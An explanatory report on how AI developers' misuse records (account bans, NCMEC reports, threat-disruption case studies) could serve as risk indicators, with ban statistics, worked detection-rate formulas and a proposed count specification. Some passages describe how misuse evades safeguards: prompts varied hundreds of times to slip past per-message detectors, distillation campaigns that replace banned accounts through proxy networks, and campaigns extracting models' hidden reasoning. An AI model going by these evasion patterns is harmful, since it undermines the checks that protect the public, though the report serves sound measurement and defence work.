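# Misuse reports, account bans and threat disruptions as risk indicators for AI developers

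## What misuse reports, account bans and risk indicators are

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), forbid customers to use the models for harmful purposes such as fraud, hacking and weapons development. Such use is called misuse. Developers search for it, and when they find it they may close the account, report the user to an authority or publish a description of what the user was doing. These actions leave records of what people actually did with a model, which can supplement laboratory tests of what a model could help someone do.

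A regulator or a developer's own risk team may want to turn records of misuse reports, account bans and threat disruptions into a risk indicator, meaning a figure whose rise would mean that the developer's models are enabling more harm. But every such figure depends both on how much misuse occurs and on how much of it the developer finds.

### From the request to the published case

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write affectionate messages to a woman he has met online and intends to rob. If the model refuses, he has attempted misuse but received no help. He may then take the same request to another company's model, and the first company will have no record of what he does there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such operations seldom keep to one platform, and that some use different AI models for different parts of the work.

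Misuse can be studied later only if there is a log of the exchange. When businesses use Claude through its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, Anthropic by default deletes prompts and answers within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps the text for up to two years if a classifier (an automated detector for a particular kind of content) flags the chat as a violation, and keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores no text, except where it must do so to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so the only record of a case may be a score.

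Missing text matters most when misuse is visible only across many prompts. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a detector that checks each one separately may find nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason why, since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including for customers who previously had no retention. Text can also go unlogged by accident. For eleven months, a wrongly applied internal setting kept flagged traffic from Anthropic's contractors out of both the logs and the review process, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A later scan of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

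The next stage is the flag, which marks activity for attention before anyone decides what to do about it. A flag can come from a detector, a reviewer or an outside tip. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several detection methods: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users can also report content. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of account-level misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds that its investigators compare unusual spikes in activity with normal use and monitor hacker forums, because some misuse gets past the existing detectors. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that those detectors produce both false positives and false negatives. If they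 miss the fraudster, his case usually ends here unless someone outside the company notices him.

People then review some of the flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They may find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. A reviewer who sees only a few polite love letters could reasonably dismiss them. Reviewers also do not catch what the detectors miss. For instance, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that in this area the company's experts look at a case only when a classifier has flagged it.

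Even if the reviewer recognises the fraud, the result may not be an account ban, which is the closing of an account for breaking the developer's rules. The usual response to problematic content in ChatGPT is a warning or a blocked reply, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". The company is stricter about violence. It aims to cut off access as soon as it establishes a bannable offence, and it may also close the user's other accounts. One offender can therefore add no bans, one ban or several to the count, and an appeal may later reduce it.

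OpenAI does not report most bans to an authority, even bans for violence. It investigates a limited subset of cases further against structured criteria, and notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It reports child sexual abuse material instead to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

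Fewer cases reach publication than any other stage. Publication normally follows a disruption, in which a developer investigates and cuts off a particular actor or network, usually involving several accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the sequence: the team detects the activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves the safeguards, and shares its findings "when relevant". A 2026 case involving a scam network in Cambodia followed most of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp instead of a flag. OpenAI cut the network off, passed signals to industry partners and authorities, and published the case on 31 July.

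Our fraudster, working alone with an ordinary scheme, would probably never reach this stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse.

### The three public records

This process produces three separate records. Developers publish their own account ban totals; Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. They also publish how many reports they have sent to authorities, and Anthropic reports sending 15,079 to NCMEC in the same six months. The threat intelligence teams at OpenAI and Anthropic write the disruption reports, which consist mainly of case studies.

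Misuse reports, account bans and threat disruptions are counted in different units. A network of forty accounts adds forty to a ban total and perhaps one case study to a disruption report. The records also cover different groups of users. Anthropic's ban figure also includes accounts that breached its terms of service or its rules on which regions may use Claude, so it could include someone who signed up from an unsupported country and asked for help with homework. The three records therefore can't be meaningfully added together, and a rise in one may not appear in the others.

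### Key risk indicators and their limits

A key risk indicator is a measure that risk managers track over time because changes in it signal changes in risk. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it triggers an action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines key risk indicators as measurable signals that serve as proxies for risk, and uses if-then rules to link each one to a key control indicator, a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, then the developer must maintain a stated level of security so that the chance of the model causing more than $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. Under the framework, a developer that cannot reach the required level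 of control must pause development until it can.

The limit in that example is on a capability, and Campos and colleagues consider capabilities the most important thing to limit. Misuse enters their scheme in two other places. They ask developers to watch for changes in the outside world, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. They also suggest that after release a developer could track real incidents through its API logs and set limits on those, as a check on whether its earlier risk estimate was too optimistic.

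However, one *control* indicator on their list, the number of API interactions per month in which a user has got past the safeguards, is very close to a count of misuse. The same log can be used to measure either the threat or the defences, so whoever builds the indicator has to decide which one it measures before the number changes. Otherwise, someone presenting a jump in bans could treat it as evidence of either danger or diligence, depending on which suits them.

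The older literature on corporate risk is stricter about timing. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), a guide commissioned by the accounting bodies behind the COSO risk-management framework, requires a key risk indicator to give an early signal of increasing exposure. Management sets the trigger levels in advance, along with the action to take at each one. A performance indicator, by contrast, mostly reports past results. For a company that sells on credit, the debts it wrote off last quarter are a performance indicator, while a review of its 25 largest customers' accounts to see which of them may soon be unable to pay is a risk indicator.

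### Lagging and leading

A count of account bans is a lagging indicator because a developer can ban someone for misusing a model only after the misuse has begun. A leading indicator would change before the harmful activity started.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event one is trying to anticipate. Beasley and colleagues advise starting from the loss and working backwards through the intermediate events to the root cause, looking for something measurable at each step. Their example is a firm that breaks the terms of its loans. The wider economy changes first, then sales fall and cash runs short, and then the firm breaches its terms, so falling sales are a lagging indicator of the downturn but a leading indicator of the breach.

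A case that Anthropic published in September 2026 has the same structure. One operator, a suspected affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. These credentials provided access in most of the confirmed break-ins linked to that operator. The wider group's practice was to steal data and threaten to leak it unless the victim paid. A ban while the operator was collecting credentials would have come after the misuse of Claude began but before the break-ins and extortion, while a ban during the break-ins would have come before only the extortion.

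The closer an indicator is to the root cause, the more time it leaves to respond, and in this kind of crime there may be very little. In one of the group's intrusions, only hours passed between first access and the bulk theft of data. The argument also applies only to harms with visible early steps. Frequent small intrusions may well be a warning of a large one, but if someone planned a single attack with a handful of innocuous-looking prompts, the ban count would not rise beforehand.

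### What the records leave out

Criminologists faced the problem of missing cases long before AI developers did. They call these cases the "dark figure", meaning occurrences that count as crimes by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics of the agency that supplies the data. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes two camps. "Realists" wanted statistics to capture as much of the crime that really takes place as possible. "Institutionalists" argued that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised and legitimate responses to it.

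The institutionalists are partly right about AI, because misuse is by definition a breach of the developer's rules, and a developer that rewrites its rules changes how much misuse there is. But a woman who loses her savings to the fraudster has lost them whether or not a classifier detected the fraud. An indicator of harm has to aim to measure what the realists mean, all the harm that occurs, even if nobody can observe it directly.

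Biderman and Reiss concluded that the main question about any new way of uncovering the "dark figure" of unrecorded crime is which events it selects, ahead of how many it reveals. They describe the data as events "defined, captured, and processed" by some institution. Anthropic's reports to NCMEC illustrate this. Of the 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, Anthropic attributes 12,614 to hash-matching, which finds copies of already identified images, and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new material. Known images may be that much more common among users, but they are also much easier to find, and the figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

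A simple identity shows how the pieces combine:

true cases found = activity × prevalence × detection rate

recorded cases = true cases found ÷ precision

Activity is the total amount of use, measured in the record's own unit, such as active accounts. Prevalence is the share of that activity that is misuse, detected or not. The detection rate is the share of misuse that the developer finds. Precision is the share of recorded cases that really were misuse. Dividing the number of correctly detected cases by precision gives the total number recorded, including innocent users recorded by mistake.

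The detection rate combines the earlier stages. If 80% of misusing accounts leave a usable log, detectors flag half of those, and reviewers confirm half of the flagged accounts, the detection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A change at any stage changes the rate, so Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule could raise the number of cases found even if users behave as before.

Now take a service with 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are engaged in misuse, and let the detection rate double from 20% to 40%:

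10,000,000 × 0.1% × 20% = 2,000, whereas 10,000,000 × 0.1% × 40% = 4,000.

If precision stays at 80% and every recorded case ends in a ban, the published total of bans doubles from 2,500 to 5,000, even though there are still 10,000 misusing accounts. An outsider who sees only the two totals might conclude that misuse had doubled.

Even an outsider who knows the activity and the precision can work out only the product of prevalence and detection rate from the count. A developer would find 2,000 true cases if 10,000 accounts were misusing its model and it caught 20% of them, or if 40,000 were and it caught 5%.

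## Deciding what to count

Outsiders face this problem with Anthropic's ban totals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, but it gives neither a detection rate nor the number of active accounts with that total (Anthropic, 2026). A ban total also depends on which rules the developer enforces and what it treats as one case, so anyone building an indicator has to settle both before counting.

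### Anthropic's half-yearly totals

The series starts with the 1.1 million bans that Anthropic (2025) reported for the second half of 2024. The reported total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also publishes how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The last two columns below are ratios of its rounded figures.

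| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

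Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. This could mean that precision fell, so that a larger share of the banned accounts had done nothing wrong.

Appeals give only a wide range for the number of mistaken bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, only the 42,000 overturned bans were mistakes, or 0.4% of the total. This is almost certainly too low, since some innocent people give up or open a new account, and reviewers can reject a valid appeal. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, 10.6% of all bans were mistakes, or about 1.2 million. This is probably too high, because someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal any one ban.

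The change over time is somewhat more informative. Successful appeals per 1,000 bans tripled, while unsuccessful ones fell only slightly, from 35 to 31, so a drop in appeals from guilty users doesn't explain the higher success rate well. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, or its reviewers became more willing to reverse decisions, or wrongly banned users became more willing to appeal. More mistakes seems the most likely explanation, because Anthropic was banning eight times as many accounts, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the overturned bans relate to appeals from the same six months.

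Even a perfect appeals process would test whether a ban was correct under the rules, not whether the user was doing harm. Someone banned for doing homework from an unsupported country would rightly lose an appeal, so the ban would look correct even though there was no misuse. The share of bans that involve misuse could therefore be far lower than appeal results suggest.

Some bans in the 2026 total probably had little to do with dangerous use. Early that year, Anthropic clashed with customers over third-party tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that developers paying $100 to $200 a month had been locked out, and quoted a customer who said Anthropic had banned him for making a Mac app that tracked his usage. Such a ban adds as much to the total as a ban for writing ransomware.

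### The grounds for a ban

In its pages for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic gave only one ground for action against an account, which was breaking its Usage Policy (its list of forbidden uses). When it published the figure for the second half of 2025 in January 2026, it added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy.

The new wording may mark a series break, a change that makes earlier and later figures incomparable. If Anthropic began to include regional and contractual bans in the second half of 2025, that could account for some or all of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. But the company may equally have banned people on these grounds all along and only then described its practice in full. It has not published the number of bans on each ground, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The total can also change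 a lot without new wording. It fell by more than a third between the first two periods, while the stated grounds stayed the same.

Anthropic used the same wording for 1.45 million bans and for 11.4 million, so the wording alone cannot explain the eightfold rise. Anthropic could have enforced one of the listed grounds much more strictly, but it does not explain the rise on the page where it reports the figures.

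According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filings that it had expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators in August and September 2026. The expansion came after the 11.4 million bans, so it can't have caused them, but it could well raise the total for the second half of 2026. That total will probably not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

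Growth is a better candidate. Revenue is the closest public proxy for how much people use Claude, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports enough figures for a rough estimate. Anthropic took in $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.956 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $16.286 billion for the first half, $4.731 billion of it in the first quarter. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue was between $1.382 billion and $4.731 billion, the second half of 2025 brought in between $2.8 billion and $6.1 billion. Revenue then grew between 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and bans per dollar of revenue rose between 1.3-fold and threefold.

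So growth could explain much of the rise in bans, though probably not all of it. The estimate is weak because revenue is a poor proxy for the number of accounts. Free accounts bring in no revenue, while a large company may spend millions through a single account. If existing customers spent more, the number of accounts grew more slowly than revenue, and growth explains less of the rise.

### Requests, accounts, actors and networks

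A developer can count misuse in at least four units. A request is one message to the model. An account is the unit the developer can close. An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts. A network is a set of accounts that investigators have linked through shared infrastructure or coordinated behaviour, even if they don't know who runs it.

The choice of what to count can change a figure by a factor of millions. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to distill theirs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran three distillation campaigns against Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent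 accounts. Anthropic could report three violations if it counted campaigns, about 24,000 if it counted accounts, or more than 16 million if it counted exchanges.

Accounts are the easiest unit to count because each ban is a separate decision that leaves a record an auditor can check. But an actor can also inflate this count more easily than any other. The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models, and one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

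Because of this replacement, faster detection can raise the ban total without any increase in misuse. Suppose a network always keeps 20,000 accounts running, and the developer takes a month on average to find and close each one. Over six months, the network adds about 120,000 bans. If the developer improves its detectors and closes each account within a week, the same network adds about 520,000. The total more than quadruples, even though the operator is sending no more traffic than before, and possibly less. About 22 networks of that size, with weekly replacement, could account for all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans, though nobody outside the company knows whether anything like that happened.

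The number of accounts is also a poor way to rank actors. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, less than 5% of the 24,000, but generated 3.4 million exchanges, about a fifth of the total.

**Requests.** Counting requests avoids that distortion because it measures how much the actor got out of the model. This matters a great deal for distillation, where more outputs mean more training data, but less for a crime where one good answer is enough. But a user who rephrases a forbidden question a hundred times counts as a hundred violations, and an AI agent can turn a single instruction into thousands of requests.

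Requests are also hard to count when misuse is visible only across many prompts. Thousands of honest customers might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, much as the distillers did. The misuse becomes clear only when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so the developer has to identify the network before it can count the requests.

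OpenAI saw a similar pattern in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is about four requests per user over two days, few enough that a detector checking one account at a time could miss them. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and an indicator of harm should count attempts separately from successes.

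**Actors.** For most serious harms, a risk team wants to know how many people or groups are trying to do something dangerous, and the number of actors comes closest to measuring that. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still counts as one actor. But investigators have to work out who is behind each account, and they may be wrong or unable to prove it. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reports that over 15,000 accounts were associated with the distillation campaign against OpenAI. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. An outsider can't tell from this how many actors were behind the accounts.

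An actor count also doesn't measure scale. DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, and MiniMax, with 13 million, each count as one actor. Better investigation can also lower the count. If investigators discover that 50 supposedly independent fraudsters work for the same scam centre, 50 actors become one.

**Networks.** Investigators need only evidence that accounts belong together to count networks. In the DeepSeek case, this evidence included identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. OpenAI already enforces its rules by closing whole groups of linked accounts at once. 日本時事新聞 reports that these closures affect thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number grew sharply over the summer of 2026.

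Networks and actors do not match one to one. A proxy service mixes distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so one network can carry several actors as well as people who only wanted cheaper access. An actor can also buy access from several proxies.

For most harms, it is best to count actors and record the number of accounts and requests for each. An account that investigators cannot link to any other should count as one actor. Distillation is an exception because the harm grows with the volume of output, so the main figure should be the number of successful exchanges. Counting networks is most useful as a fallback when investigators can see that accounts belong together but not who controls them.

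Developers can also weight misuse by revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Because this measure is a share, it doesn't automatically rise as the business grows, and it stays the same if the same spending is split between a thousand accounts. But heavy users dominate it, and someone who asks a few dozen questions about a pathogen barely affects it because they spend almost nothing. The estimate also includes breaches of the commercial terms and counts only violations that Anthropic has found, so the company warned that it may change as monitoring improves.

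### Breaking the total down

Even with better units, a single total would still count using a model for ransomware together with using it for homework from an unsupported country. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, requires providers to report their content moderation in more detail, using standard templates. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI divides its actions by the type of illegal content or broken rule, the detection method and the restriction imposed. It also separates actions against illegal content from actions against content that only breaks its terms, and cases it found itself from those that began with a user's notice or a government order.

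If Anthropic divided its 11.4 million bans in the same way, much of the uncertainty about them would disappear. A breakdown by reason would show how many were regional or contractual. A breakdown by detection method would show whether the increase came from one new classifier or from every source, including user complaints, which do not depend on the company's own detectors. Anthropic already publishes such a breakdown for its child-safety reports.

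In its DSA figures, OpenAI records each action separately. It may take several over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, so there are more actions than items. It files warnings under suspensions of service, so a reader could easily mistake them for temporary bans. Some categories overlap, which makes it unsafe to add them together. OpenAI also sorts user notices by what the user alleged, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none at all. A wave of mistaken complaints about fraud would therefore appear as a rise in fraud notices.

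Both companies' reports also cover only part of their business. OpenAI's figures for 2025 concern users in the EU and a list of services that includes ChatGPT, its search function and the video generator Sora 1, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the features of the Claude.ai chat service that the law applies to. Either report could therefore miss a distillation campaign that ran through the API. Anthropic also includes web addresses blocked by its search provider, which adds another unit, and notes that the templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI cautions against directly comparing services or periods, because products, policies and measurement methods change.

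The templates are therefore a good model for the columns of a misuse record, but their totals are a poor substitute for an indicator.

### A specification for a usable count

A count is usable when a second person would get the same number from the same cases. To make this possible, each case needs the following fields.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One actor, with the number of linked accounts and requests | One network with 20,000 accounts outweighs thousands of separate offenders |
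| Harm category | The harmful purpose that reviewers found, with one main category per case | Regional and contractual bans swamp the dangerous cases |
| Severity | How bad the intended harm was, and how far the actor got | A refused question counts the same as a successful attack |
| Rule version | The date of the rules that the actor broke | A new prohibition looks like new misuse |
| Detector version | The detector or outside tip that found the case, and the method used to link accounts | An improved classifier looks like new misuse |
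| Denominator | The amount of activity that the detectors covered in the same period | Growth in customers looks like growth in risk |

A developer could start with the harm categories in its own disruption reports. In September 2026 Anthropic used seven: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Breaches with no harmful purpose, such as signing up from an unsupported country, need a category outside the indicator. The indicator should count them only if investigators find misuse behind them, as they did with the distillation accounts, which also broke the regional rules.

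Severity needs two scores. The first measures the harm the actor intended, from a nuisance such as spam to mass casualties. The second measures how far the actor got, from a refusal by the model, to help from the model, to evidence that the actor used that help on a real target. With a single score, a failed attempt to build a biological weapon and a successful small fraud might get the same number, although they call for different responses.

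The number of violations can rise simply because the rules changed. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began explicitly prohibiting attempts to extract protected reasoning and requiring anyone who resells direct access to its models to get approval first. An unapproved reseller that had operated openly for a year could become a violator that day. For the first period after such a change, the developer should classify its cases under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see how much of any rise comes from the rule change.

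The denominator has to cover the same usage as the numerator. If a developer stores no text for some of its business customers and can't search their traffic, it should leave them out of the denominator, or the rate will be too low. For an actor count, the natural denominator would be the number of people using the service, but nobody knows that number. Active accounts are a workable substitute, preferably excluding those already identified as fraudulent, because a proxy network adds its 20,000 accounts to this number too.

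A finished entry might then report 14 newly confirmed actors in cyber operations from January to June, among 20 million active accounts covered by the detector, or 0.7 per million accounts. All 14 received help from the model and intended at least serious financial damage. The entry would also state that the count used the rules of 1 January and version 7 of the detector. A rise in this count would be far harder to attribute to harmless requests, such as homework, than a rise in the 11.4 million figure.

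## Checking what a reported number means

Few published figures come with all of those fields, so readers usually have to work out what a number contains. NCMEC's count of AI-related reports shows how misleading a figure can be. NCMEC receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. An indicator built on that series would have risen 22-fold in its last year, mostly for reasons unrelated to misuse of AI models.

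### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports through an account called Amazon AI Services. It had been scanning images and videos from the public web to remove illegal material before training its models. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had flagged the files because their hashes matched those of known images of real victims.

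Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. Some hash-matching tools match similar fingerprints as well as identical ones, so they can still detect an image after someone has resized or cropped it. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures.

In April 2026, Amazon (2026) answered questions from Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its staff had by then reviewed the 1,098,047 matches it had reported and confirmed 4,376 of them, so the precision of the original reports was about 0.4%. The company retracted the other 1,093,671.

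A detector can produce a result like that without being especially inaccurate. Amazon says it scanned "billions of pieces" of content. If that means two billion, wrongly matching one innocent file in about 1,800 would have been enough to generate all the false reports. Only about one file in 460,000 was confirmed material, so false matches far outnumbered confirmed ones.

Even the 4,376 confirmed files were images Amazon found on the web, and nobody had used a model to make them or asked a model about them. Amazon attributes 99.97% of the reports to training data from outside sources. A misuse indicator should therefore count almost none of the 1.1 million reports.

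### How one checkbox misled the press and lawmakers

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about the form, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for very different reasons. These include known abuse material in training data, newly generated material, text prompts asking for such material, and attempts to upload known images as part of a prompt. NCMEC's technical documentation defines the label much more narrowly, as content that the company believes is AI-generated. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text box, but they may not do so when software files thousands of reports a day.

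In July 2025, NCMEC told the New York Times that it had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times article, described all of them as reports of AI-generated material and attributed 380,000 to Amazon. The next day, the Times published a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create such material. The correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, was still wrong about Amazon's reports.

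In September, NCMEC published its own half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). It gave a rise from 6,835 AI-related reports to 440,419 and called the year's increases alarming, but didn't break the number down. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. Amazon's reports were relevant to the bill because it was about keeping abuse material out of AI training data, but they weren't evidence of a rise in AI-generated material.

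The two half-year totals also differ from each other. Amazon's 380,000 reports and the 75,027 that OpenAI filed in the same six months add up to about 455,000, more than NCMEC's own total of 440,419. NCMEC may have decided that some of these reports had no real connection to AI, or removed some after July. It published the lower figure without an explanation.

The misreading lasted until Bloomberg published its investigation in late January 2026. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She accepted that Amazon's reports were poor but pointed out that NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox inconsistently. She asked it to correct the public record and to let companies state exactly what part AI played in each case.

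According to an update by Pfefferkorn, NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul that would allow clearer reporting. However, companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even with a better form, the information would depend on what they chose to enter. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

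A better form would have prevented only one of the two errors here. A box for "known material found in training data" would have stopped people from reading Amazon's reports as evidence of AI-generated images, and automated software could have ticked it as easily as the existing one. The reports would still have included false positives, which only Amazon could have found. In January the company told Bloomberg that it didn't have the data for an actionable report, yet by April it had reviewed the matches and sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed material.

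NCMEC could still have asked sooner, because the figures by company would have shown that something had changed at Amazon. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and Pfefferkorn calculates that this jumped to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025.

### The 2025 total without Amazon

Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. At the end of March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave the first breakdown of the remainder. The table follows the wording on NCMEC's overview page, which differs slightly.

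| NCMEC's category | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Material that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | more than 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it by uploading a file and using text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users using AI to "engage or alter" an existing file, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI in exploitation, such as in chats | more than 3,000 |
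| A connection to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 330,000, so roughly 70,000 reports have no category. Rounding is too small to account for that many.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds the second, third and fourth rows together and reports more than 182,000 cases of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated material. Most of these cases come from the fourth row, whose wording is vague. Altering an existing image with AI creates new material, but "engaging" with a file might mean only uploading it to a chatbot, which is serious misuse that doesn't produce a new image. In its March release, NCMEC described the same row as altering or manipulating files, which would have resolved the ambiguity, but it didn't keep that wording.

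The only row that clearly concerns finished AI-generated material has about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the 1.5 million. This is a lower bound, because some of the 133,000 unclear reports and the 70,000 uncategorised ones probably belong there too.

Removing Amazon's reports also shrinks the increase but doesn't eliminate it. If Amazon ticked the AI box on all 30,759 of its reports in 2024, other filers sent about 36,000 that year. If it ticked the box on none, they sent all 67,000. Their total therefore rose between sixfold and elevenfold in 2025, to about 400,000. A few companies may again account for much of this. X.AI, which develops the Grok models, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Those reports and OpenAI's from the first half of the year make up more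 than half of the 400,000, assuming NCMEC classed them all as AI-related.

After the Bloomberg story, Pfefferkorn and Techdirt overcorrected, concluding that companies were reporting little AI-generated material. They based this on a statement by Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, that apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports came in very small volumes. But 400,000 reports is not a small volume, and McNulty may have been speaking only of reports about training data, the subject of the investigation.

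Companies wrongly ticked the checkbox on about a million reports, but they also left many AI-generated files unlabelled. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files labelled just over 11,000. Files and reports are different units, so 158,000 can't replace the 7,000 figure, but the true number of reports involving such files is probably well above 7,000.

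Figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, provide a partial check because they don't depend on the American form. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the hotline identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% compares six months with twelve. The monthly rate rose about 2.8-fold. The hotline may have searched harder, but its figures make it unlikely that Amazon's scanning alone explains the growth in AI-generated material.

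### The series from OpenAI and Anthropic

Counts from a single developer avoid the problem of one company's numbers dwarfing the others. They also measure misuse more directly, since they mostly concern what users did with a product. But the two best-known series still need careful interpretation.

| Developer | Period | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | 947 reports |
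| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 reports |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 reports |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 613 items |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 items |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports |

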